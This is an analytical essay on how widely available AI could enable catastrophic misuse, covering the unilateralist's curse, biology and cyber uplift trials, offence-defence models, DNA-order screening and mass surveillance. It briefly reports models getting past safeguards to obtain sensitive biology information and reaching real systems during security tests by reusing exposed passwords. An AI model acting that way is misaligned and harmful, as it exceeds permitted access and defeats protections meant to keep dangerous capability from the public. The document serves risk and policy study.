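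### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose twenty countries can each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere, but doing so would in fact be harmful. Every government cares only about the common good, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging the spraying safe. The chance that all twenty refrain is 0.95^20, or 36 per cent. There is therefore a 64 per cent chance that at least one goes ahead and affects the whole world.

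Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, from which the example of the twenty countries comes, show how such errors arise. Let V be the true value of an act, which is negative if the act is harmful. Each actor's estimate is V plus a random error, and F(x) is the probability that the error is at most x. An actor goes ahead if the estimate is above zero, which has probability p = 1 − F(−V). With N independent actors, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

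1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − F(−V)^N

If the act's true value, V, is −1 and the actors' errors in estimating it follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, each actor has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly judging the act to be beneficial. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is about 50 per cent with four actors and 97 per cent with twenty.

Nobody in this model is selfish, and the estimates are correct on average, but the most optimistic actor decides for everyone. Adding more people makes the group's average estimate more accurate but also makes the highest estimate more extreme.

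Austin's rabbits are the clearest historical case. Many people could have introduced them, but he was the one who thought a few "could do little harm". The hydrogen bomb is a more doubtful example. In the late 1970s perhaps four governments knew how it worked, and each kept the secret. Staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* then worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

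The decision to release a powerful model's weights has the same structure. If ten developers could each release a model that is too dangerous, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of thinking it safe, the chance that at least one releases it is 65 per cent. Real developers read much of the same research and run similar tests, so their errors are probably correlated, which makes a release somewhat less likely.

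Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, which says that well-meaning actors in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. They describe three ways to do this.

The simplest approach is for the actors to share evidence and reasoning before any of them acts. This fails if they do not know who the others are, or if the information itself is dangerous.

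An actor can also allow for the curse without talking to anyone. A sensible bidder at an auction bids less because the winner has often overestimated the prize. In the same way, an actor can ask what the act is probably worth if everyone else has decided against it. In one version of the model, when there are two actors, each should go ahead only if its own estimate exceeds 0.54. With four actors, the threshold rises to 1.

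The third way is to let the group decide, whatever each actor privately believes. Actors can defer to the law, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. Voting works very well if errors are independent. If twenty countries are each wrong 5 per cent of the time, the chance that a majority wrongly approves is less than one in a billion.

A group of biologists tried something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause held until scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, drew up safety guidelines the following February. But Rees and Pinker point out that research has since become more international and commercial, and that nobody can enforce such rules worldwide. A few dozen laboratories could also agree much more easily than everyone who can download a model.

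*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects that the unilateralist's curse affects only actors who fail to allow for it, which Bostrom and colleagues accept for sufficiently rational actors. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* goes further, arguing that acting without general consent usually does good. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful rebels better than failed ones, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some extra rashness helped.

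The critics' argument is strong for leaks, inventions and unpopular ideas, where a mistake usually does limited harm and a success can spread. It is much weaker where a mistake could kill millions and nobody could undo it, because no number of earlier successes would make up for the harm.

The same arithmetic can block a good action when everyone has to agree. If a good treaty needs twenty signatures and each government has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, the treaty has a 64 per cent chance of failing.

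## When one failure becomes a catastrophe

If millions of people own a dangerous technology, someone will probably misuse it or lose control of it, but most such failures would hurt only a few people. Premise 4 is that one failure, or a few, would be catastrophic. Whether that is true depends largely on how the harm grows after the first failure.

Some harm *spreads by itself*. If one person releases a contagious virus, the people who catch it pass it on without meaning to, so a single release can kill people on every continent. Physical processes could in principle do the same. Bostrom writes that in 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the sea. Calculations showed it would not, and the first nuclear test confirmed them. But in 1954, a bomb that American scientists expected to yield about 6 megatons yielded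 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of its ingredients would not react.

Other harm becomes catastrophic only when it adds up. Civilization can survive the loss of one city, but perhaps not of several hundred. For the harm to reach that point, many attackers have to destroy things faster than other people can rebuild.

Most harm stays local. A car bomb kills people nearby, and then the city repairs the street. Terrorists have set off many thousands of bombs in the past fifty years without bringing civilization close to collapse.

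### Ease against destructiveness

Bostrom argues that a technology can threaten civilization if it makes moderate harm extremely easy to cause, or extreme harm moderately easy to cause. In two of his hypothetical examples, five people working for a year can make a small bomb ("moderately easy nukes") or a deadly pathogen ("moderately easy bio-doom"). In a third, "very easy nukes", anyone can make a portable hydrogen bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon.

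Suppose each hydrogen bomb kills a million people and each small bomb kills 50,000. Bostrom's threshold for civilizational devastation is about 1.2 billion deaths. The last column of the table assumes that each person takes part in only one attack.

| Weapon | Work per attack | Attacks needed | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy nukes | One person, one afternoon | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Moderately easy nukes | Five people, one year | 24,000 | 120,000 |
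| Moderately easy bio-doom | Five people, one year | 1 | 5 |

Bostrom guesses that about 8,000 people worldwide would be willing to destroy civilization, which would be more than enough to do it with the first or third weapon. With the second, all 8,000 would have to form teams and build small bombs for 15 years while every government hunted them. The bombs would still kill enormous numbers of people, but civilization would probably have time to respond.

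A long economic collapse would also meet Bostrom's definition. If people fled the cities after the first few dozen bombs, such a collapse might happen long before 1.2 billion people had died.

A vulnerability can also be temporary. Bostrom considers it over once people have a reasonably affordable way to prevent unacceptable damage. Premise 4 might therefore be true of a technology for only ten years, but that could be long enough for a catastrophe.

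### Biology

A contagious disease spreads by itself, but few diseases could devastate civilization in Bostrom's sense. One that infected 80 per cent of the world's people would have to kill almost a fifth of those infected. Smallpox was lethal enough, killing about three in ten of the people it infected, though vaccination eventually eradicated it.

Righetti's central estimate of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic is far lower. With AI help, Righetti estimates one such epidemic a century. Even at that rate, it would take 48,000 years to reach 1.2 billion deaths. The danger to civilization comes almost entirely from the small chance of something much worse than the central estimate. One candidate is bacteria built from mirror images of life's normal molecules. Nobody can make them yet, but in 2024 a group of scientists warned in the journal *Science* that they might evade the defences of people,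 animals and plants, and recommended that nobody make them.

The best evidence on how much AI helps beginners in a real laboratory comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Its 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 working without human guidance on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual filters for dangerous requests.

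AI made no clear difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69 per cent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without it. The researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.7 to 2.6.

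Hands-on skill was a large part of the difficulty. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching than by reading. The models also often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials for one of the tasks, and a beginner may not recognize such mistakes.

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. The trial is better evidence against a very large effect. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12 per cent of people would succeed without AI and 27 per cent with it, so they overestimated how well beginners would do alone and greatly overestimated how much the models would help.

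A real attacker would face obstacles that the trial removed. Hong and colleagues supplied a laboratory, equipment and all the materials, simplified some of the work and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into a complete project. An attacker would have to get equipment and materials without arousing suspicion, and could not easily find out whether a new pathogen spreads between people before releasing it. But nine of the 153 beginners completed the central tasks in at most 156 hours of laboratory time, so a few people can overcome inexperience quickly, with or without AI.

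AI helps much more with work done at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 biology novices difficult questions and programming tasks related to biosecurity. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also outscored experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken, although the experts had no AI and at most 30 minutes for each question. The models often did better alone than with a novice directing them. About 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

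These results are compatible if lack of expertise and lack of manual skill are separate obstacles and AI has so far mainly reduced the first. AI would then be most dangerous when used by people who have laboratory skills but lack specialist knowledge, and neither study tested such people.

AI companies run similar trials. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and found that it gave notable help with acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to the company's decision to apply its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. Earlier trials had only about eight to ten participants. Specialist models that work with proteins instead of words need separate assessment. In October 2026 AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was effective, but that further training might restore what the filtering had removed.

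All the trials with people used 2025 models, so they provide little evidence of how much late-2026 models would help. Better visual guidance or automated laboratories could also make manual skill less important.

### Cyberattack

There is much newer evidence of what AI can do in cyberattacks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI then built harder networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised the hardest one in every completed run, without human help.

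The network, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Earlier simulations had contained a weak path for the models to find, but no one had deliberately planted one in this network. The models tested their own hypotheses and built or repaired tools.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168 per run. The older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but typically needed 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time.

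The conditions favoured the models. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, and no security team was watching. A setup error also gave the models extra access at the start, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) calls a head start. All twelve runs succeeded, but that is compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 per cent, and every run attacked the same network.

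The missing security team matters most for judging attacks on well-run companies. If an attack takes ten steps and defenders have a 10 per cent chance of noticing each one, they have about a 65 per cent chance of noticing at least one. The missing safeguards matter less in the long run, because users could remove any safeguards from an open-weight model. If open-weight models remain about half a year behind, one could match GPT-6.2 Astra around the middle of 2027.

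AISI considers the result consistent with OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for hacking. OpenAI reserves that rating for models that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. Results on real software were more mixed. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that the model succeeded on 63 per cent of the company's easy challenges, 30 per cent of its medium ones and 39 per cent of its hard ones, but solved none in the "elite" category.

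In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or growing almost sixfold a year, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Newer models have exceeded that trend.

Criminals have started to use these abilities, though mostly in familiar ways. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were combining ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new. AI was making attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, which mainly hurt organizations that had neglected basic security.

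An attack can also begin by accident. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, usually by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords (Martin 2026, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

Even so, most cyberattacks are local. At the median price in the AISI test, $1 million would pay for about 6,000 attempts, but civilization could survive a crime wave in which thousands of companies lost data. To cause a catastrophe, attackers would have to do damage faster than people could repair it. If each attack stopped a thousandth of the world economy for a week, they would have to succeed 26,000 times a year, against different targets, to keep half the economy idle. If each repair took a year, 500 successes a year would be enough.

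Attacks that physically destroy equipment or hit services that many others need, such as electricity, are therefore much more dangerous than attacks that lock or steal files. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. No attack so far has come close to Bostrom's threshold. NotPetya, one of the most expensive cyberattacks on record, cost a little over 0.01% of world output in 2017.

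A worm that finds new ways into machines, like the one Guan and colleagues tested, would spread the harm by itself. But people can restore computers from backups and replace ruined parts, so the damage from even a very successful worm would be less permanent than the damage from a pandemic. The worm would come closest to causing a catastrophe if it disabled power, communications and payments everywhere at once, because repair crews need all three.

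### Armed machines

A drone carrying explosives does local harm, and at 2025 production rates, deaths from such drones would take decades to add up to a catastrophe. AI can write much of a drone's software, but attackers still have to buy, arm and transport the machines.

However, small attacks can provoke much larger ones. In 1914 a man with a pistol killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, and the war that followed killed millions. If a group used drones to kill a head of government, and the victim's country blamed a nuclear-armed rival, the resulting war could kill millions much faster. Cheap drones would let more people carry out such an attack, but the states' own weapons would cause the destruction. The risk therefore depends as much on how governments behave in a crisis as on how many people own drones.

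### The offence-defence balance

Defenders will also have AI to use against each of these dangers. The *offence-defence balance* compares the resources needed to cause a harm with those needed to prevent or absorb it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists other versions of the term, which measure the extent of damage or the difficulty of an attack, and suggests that it is more useful to ask how AI will shift the balance than which side is ahead.

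In 2019 the researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that the balance between attack and defense can change when both sides invest more, even if neither gains a new kind of weapon. In their models of invasion and cyberattack, growing investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

A simple example shows why. Suppose a program has ten flaws. An attacker has a chance a of finding each one, and the defender has a chance d of finding and repairing it first. If all these chances are independent, the probability that the attacker ends up with at least one usable flaw is

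1 − (1 − a(1 − d))^10

The table shows what happens when both sides search equally well, so that a and d are the same.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker has a usable flaw |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9.5% |

When an attacker and a defender both search software badly for flaws, the attacker rarely finds any. When both search moderately well, the attacker finds several, and the defender has usually missed at least one of them. When both search almost perfectly, the defender has repaired nearly everything. If cheap AI improves searching by both sides, software could go through a dangerous period and come out safer than before. Defenders would do better still if they searched first and both sides used the same model, because it would tend to find the same flaws for both.

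This favourable result depends on defenders repairing every flaw they find. If they repaired only nine in ten, the attacker's chance in the last row would rise from 9.5 to 68 per cent. If they repaired half, it would be 99.9 per cent.

### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

By mid-November 2026, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent, according to the French technology site Clubic.

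A steady share is only partly reassuring. If the share stays at 1.4 per cent while the number of flaws doubles, attackers are using about 1,400 flaws instead of fewer than 700. That does not necessarily mean twice as many attacks, since criminals may spread the same number of attacks over more flaws. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that in early November officials had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in discoveries. But the agency's chief, Richard Horne, was about to warn of a "real prospect" of one. The figures also cover only recorded flaws and detected attacks.

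Fixing software flaws takes longer than finding them. Software makers have issued fixes at record rates, and the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand flaws in one month. Yet when VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI, it counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4 per cent were marked as fixed. Some of the reports were probably recent, so the eventual share should be higher. After a maintainer publishes a fix, every user still has to install it, and the fix can show attackers where to look.

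*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models finding and repairing flaws as separate investments. Attacking stops being worthwhile once the defender's rate of discovery multiplied by its rate of repair reaches a threshold. Finding flaws ten times as fast therefore does nothing to deter attackers if repairs take ten times as long. The model implies that when both discovery and repair are expensive, a defender may rationally stay below the threshold and accept some attacks.

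### Same tools, more targets

Supporters of wide access to AI argue that defenders have the same cheap tools as attackers and far more resources. This is a strong objection to premise 4. Most people would rather stop an attack than launch one. Governments and large companies can run thousands of instances for every one a lone criminal can afford, and AI companies can use their best models for defence before anyone else has them. Defenders also have the source code and can change the system, while outsiders often have to guess how it works.

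The usual reply is that a defender must protect every target, while an attacker needs to find only one weak one. If a million organizations each have a 99.9 per cent chance of being secure, about a thousand are still exposed, and AI lets an attacker check them all with little effort. The richest organizations are also rarely the weakest. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's hopeful result depends on companies investing in defence. Many small firms, schools and hospitals will invest years late or not at all.

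Defenders may also be unable to use AI as freely as attackers. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued this in September, building on security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. A criminal loses little if an AI agent crashes somebody else's server, but an agent allowed to change a hospital's systems without approval might switch off something a patient needs.

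The reply shows that somebody will nearly always be vulnerable, but this leads to catastrophe only if harm to one target can spread. When an attacker steals one firm's records, the other 999,999 firms carry on. Banks have lived with robbery for centuries because robbing one bank doesn't usually harm the others. But harm can spread widely from an attack on a supplier whose software runs inside thousands of other companies, or on a laboratory that holds a contagious pathogen.

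Pilz and colleagues note that Garfinkel and Dafoe found the balance between attack and defence differs greatly between technologies, with missiles among those likely to favour attack. The balance is probably worse for defenders in biology than in computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers in biology already have the advantage and that AI may increase it. Part of the reason is that repair is slower in biology. A software company can send a fix to a billion computers in a day, but a new vaccine takes months to develop and test, and then health workers have to give it to people one at a time.

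## Restricting access and watching for misuse

Where repairs or vaccines would come too late, people have to stop the attack or accident itself. Premise 5, that no safeguard holds in every instance, is almost certainly true. But a safeguard that sometimes fails can still be good enough, depending on how many instances there are and how much harm one failure does.

### How reliable a safeguard has to be

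Suppose that a million instances run for ten years, that any one of them could cause a catastrophe, and that we want to keep the total risk under 1 per cent. Together they run for ten million instance-years, so the rate of catastrophes must stay below about one per billion instance-years. To confirm that rate with 95 per cent confidence, a million instances would have to run for about 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

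*Coverage*, the share of all instances that a safeguard reaches, matters as much as the safeguard's quality. Suppose each unprotected instance has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a perfect safeguard reaches 99.9 per cent of a million instances. The 1,000 it misses still create about a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe over ten years. Because the safeguard is already perfect, lowering that risk to 1 per cent would mean extending it to 99.99 per cent of instances.

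If c is the coverage and f is the share of disasters that a safeguard fails to prevent where it applies, the share of the original risk that remains is

(1 − c) + cf

A safeguard that reaches 90 per cent of instances and prevents 90 per cent of the disasters they would cause leaves 19 per cent of the risk. Preventing every disaster from those instances would reduce this to 10 per cent, and so would extending the original safeguard to all instances.

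The formula assumes that the gaps in coverage fall at random. That is reasonable for accidents, but someone planning an attack will look for an instance that the safeguard misses. Against deliberate misuse, 90 per cent coverage may therefore remove much less than 90 per cent of the risk.

The billion-year standard also applies only when a single failure would be catastrophic. Righetti models smaller epidemics, which have a 1 per cent chance of occurring each year with AI help. A measure that stopped 80 per cent of them would cut the chance over ten years from about 10 per cent to 2 per cent. Such a measure would be well worth having, even though it would fall far short of working everywhere.

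### Restricting models and chips

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose restrictions modeled on the control of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They expect the superpowers to deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening sabotage. They consider terrorists and small rogue states less predictable, so the non-proliferation part of their strategy tries to keep dangerous AI from them by restricting chips, model weights and access to hosted models.

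Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that records each chip and its buyer, and owners would have to report every resale. Inspectors would visit data centres, and tamper-evident cameras would show whether the chips were still there. The chips could estimate their location from signal delays, shut down in the wrong country, and stop working without regular authorization. They present these features as a way to reduce smuggling, not to end it.

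Tracking chips is more useful against someone training a large model than against someone running a finished one. Kimi K3, for example, takes up 1.4 terabytes and fits in the memory of about 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each. If governments could account for 99.9 per cent of ten million such chips, the missing 10,000 could still run about 550 copies.

The comparison with uranium also weakens over time, because the computing power needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb is fixed by physics.

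Hendrycks and colleagues want security for model weights to keep out well-funded terrorists and stop employees who would leak a model on principle. They think it implausible that companies could keep out the most capable states, and that trying would drive away much of the companies' foreign talent. This is a sensible priority if the main worry is the number of actors, because a government that steals a model may keep it to itself. But every company that holds a dangerous model has to protect it. If ten companies each have a 2 per cent chance a year of losing a model to somebody who publishes it, the chance that at least one model is published within ten years is 87 per cent.

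The strategy also calls for an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. The ban would have to bind every developer able to build such a model. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to the Biological Weapons Convention, but they offer no evidence that states would agree to it.

Hosted models would have several layers of protection, including refusal training, filters, identity checks and monitoring. Five independent layers that each stop 90 per cent of dangerous requests would let through one in 100,000. However, all the layers could fail together if somebody stole or published the models' weights.

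Identity checks let a company give biologists or security researchers abilities that it withholds from everyone else. The checks can confirm that somebody has a professional reason to use a model, but not what the person intends to do with it. Cutting the number of people with a capability from a million to 10,000 removes 99 per cent of the actor-years, but the risk may fall by much less. Righetti thinks trained biologists are about thirty times as likely as the wider population to attempt an attack. If all 10,000 were such biologists, the risk would fall only to about a third of its previous level.

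The table shows what happens to each restriction when a dangerous model can run on one ordinary processor at home.

| Restriction | Who has to comply | Main cost | Effect once the model runs at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted access | Every company hosting an equally capable model | Delays for honest users | None |
| Secured weights | Every company holding such a model | Slower work and fewer eligible staff | None if an equal model is public |
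| Limits on release | Every developer able to release one | Less research, privacy and competition | Can only delay stronger models |
| Tracking of chips and cloud customers | Chip sellers and data centres | Paperwork and loss of privacy | Limits only users who need many copies |
| Screening of DNA orders | Every DNA supplier and maker of synthesis machines | Checks and some delays | Still works |
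| Control of key components | Every supplier of the component | Varies with the component | Still works if the component is scarce |

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that non-proliferation is not a permanent solution. They and the AI policy researcher Helen Toner want governments to use the time it provides to make society more resilient.

Controls on physical inputs can last longer, but only if the inputs are scarce. Plutonium is scarce, and the reducers in a humanoid robot's joints are scarce for now. The motors, batteries and cameras in a small drone are also used in toys and phones, so they are more like the glass and metal in Bostrom's "easy nukes". Bostrom adds that it would be sensible to discourage research that makes a scarce input easier to produce, such as research on enriching uranium with lasers.

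### Screening DNA orders

Many laboratories order custom DNA from companies, which can compare the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and check who the customer is. This safeguard still works when the AI runs on a home computer, because a design for a pathogen can't harm anyone until somebody makes the pathogen.

Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. The share of orders screened is probably much higher, since the largest suppliers commonly screen, but an attacker can choose a small supplier. Screening also costs money and slows orders down, so companies that skip it can charge less and deliver faster.

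Suppliers that screen can still miss a dangerous purchase. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which a made-up organization with no laboratory ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. Of these, 36 shipped pieces, which together would have been enough to reconstruct the virus. The 36 included 12 of the 13 members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members promise to screen. Each supplier sees only its own orders, so reliable screening would need a way to compare orders across companies. AI makes screening harder still, because it can design sequences that work like a known toxin without closely resembling it.

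*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the biosecurity organization Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. The organization wants more than 80 per cent of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent of suppliers to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 90 per cent of the companies that screen recognized dangerous sequences, about 72 per cent of all companies would stop a dangerous order.

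A buyer who picked one company at random would then succeed 28 per cent of the time. If the buyer could try five companies without consequences, the chance of at least one success would be 81 per cent. If the first refusal led to an arrest, the chance would stay at 28 per cent however many companies the buyer planned to try. Reporting refused orders is therefore about as important as refusing them. Monrad and colleagues also want to keep attackers uncertain about which companies are lax, since a buyer who knew could go straight to one of them.

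### What the law requires

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring screening in part of the American market. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

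The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. New ones will have to refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorized. However, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the policy, quotes the biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall, who warns that the many machines already in use remain open to misuse. The government encourages manufacturers to buy these back but does not require it. Gronvall adds that people can also alter DNA without synthesizing it from scratch. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the policy will make misuse harder, but points out that somebody could order many pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers.

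The biggest gap is that the rules apply only to federally funded research. An estimated 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens receives no federal money, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Lone attackers, the main concern here, are unlikely to have federal grants, so coverage of them may be close to zero. It will be higher if certified suppliers screen all their customers, but NTI notes that nothing requires this. Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole market.

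Such a law could have effects well beyond the United States. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) estimate that American customers account for 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA purchases. Foreign suppliers would have to screen to keep those customers, and Mehta and Hopkins think this could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders. Someone could still buy from a lax supplier in the rest of the market.

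The European Union has proposed compulsory screening, with fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue, but does not expect to adopt it until 2027. Britain's guidance is voluntary. China has no national guidance, but large Chinese suppliers such as BGI belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and say they screen.

The law does even less to stop the release of open-weight models. No US federal statute requires developers to get permission before publishing weights. California requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In late 2026, members of Congress proposed three major bills, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would let the government block dangerous models, but none is law, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

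The EU's AI Act exempts most open models from some paperwork. Developers of the most powerful ones must still assess and reduce serious risks, but the Act does not forbid them from publishing the weights. China's main rules on generative AI require security assessments for certain services offered to the public there, but they do little to control how people abroad use downloaded models.

### Watching everyone

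Bostrom argues that restrictions like these would fail against something like "easy nukes", and that punishment does not deter people who are willing to die. A general solution would need preventive policing reliable enough to stop almost anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction.

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show how far this might go. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" (the Orwellian names are deliberate) around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a "patriot monitoring station", where an officer can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. If the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Bostrom thinks it might even save money at this price by preventing ordinary crime.

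Even this system might not be reliable enough against the worst weapons. If it stopped 99 per cent of the 8,000 people who Bostrom guesses would destroy civilization, 80 would remain. That is far fewer than the 1,200 needed to reach his threshold with hydrogen bombs made in a kitchen sink, but five people could reach it with a deadly enough pathogen. The tags would monitor people rather than software. An officer might see somebody start a self-copying program, but arresting that person would not stop the copies.

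False alarms would be a serious problem too. If the system wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of innocent people, it would flag eight million of them, or about 1,000 for every real plotter. Bostrom thinks that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for each plotter. This system would flag ten times that many.

Coverage would have to be worldwide. If willing destroyers are spread evenly, a country with 1 per cent of the world's population that stayed outside the system would have about 80 of them, as many as the system would miss everywhere else. Bostrom therefore argues that stabilizing the world against some technologies would also require global governance strong enough to make every state police its own people. In principle, a single dominant superpower could do this instead of a world government.

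Bostrom acknowledges that such powers could be disastrous. Surveillance could help despots crush rebellions, or let an intolerant majority hunt down anyone who lives differently. People who thought everything they said was being recorded might stop saying anything unusual. If a world government came under a bad ideology, there might be no outside country left to show that another way of living was better, and the regime could last forever.

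Small risks add up over many years of government, just as they do over many AI instances. If a world government had a 0.5 per cent chance each year of turning into a permanent tyranny, it would have a 39 per cent chance of doing so within a century. A surveillance system that depended on such a government would not be worth having if it prevented a smaller risk than that, at least for anyone who thought permanent tyranny as bad as the catastrophe.

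Waiting until the danger is obvious before building a surveillance system might not work, because the system would take years to build and a blogger might explain an easy method of mass destruction within days of a scientific discovery. One compromise is to build the system early and leave it mostly switched off. Bostrom admits that this amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism", and suggests designing it so that several independent bodies must agree before anyone can use it. That would protect against one corrupt official, but less well against a government that controlled all the bodies.

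Bostrom argues that the possibility of a civilization-destroying technology is one reason to build all this, to be weighed against other reasons, but he does not conclude that the world should do so. In the meantime he recommends narrower steps, such as background checks for staff in some laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA instead of selling synthesizers to everyone.

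### The case against extraordinary powers

The economist Robin Hanson replied to a draft of Bostrom's paper in a 2018 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom had said little about the drawbacks of stronger governance because they were already well known. Hanson objected that its benefits were well known too, and that anyone looking for new reasons to want more governance should look just as hard for new reasons to fear it.

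Hanson also doubted that small groups were becoming more dangerous, and had not seen a data series showing this for guns, bombs, germs or hacking. The post quotes Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's, who had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do. Sandberg calculated that nuclear weapons are about as lethal per dollar as AK-47 rifles. A reader replied that a thief does not pay what a weapon cost to build. This objection applies even more strongly to a model's weights.

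The lack of a trend is good evidence that individuals had not become much more destructive by 2018, but weak evidence about what a new technology might do. Part of the series that Hanson wanted now exists for hacking. AISI's measurements show a steep rise in AI models' hacking ability, but not a matching rise in damage.

Hanson also worries that extreme cases make bad policy, because it is very hard to weigh an unlikely disaster that stronger governance would prevent against an unlikely one that it would cause. This seems right about the panopticon, where both probabilities are guesses. The objection is weaker for screening DNA orders, which is cheap and could not easily turn into a tyranny.

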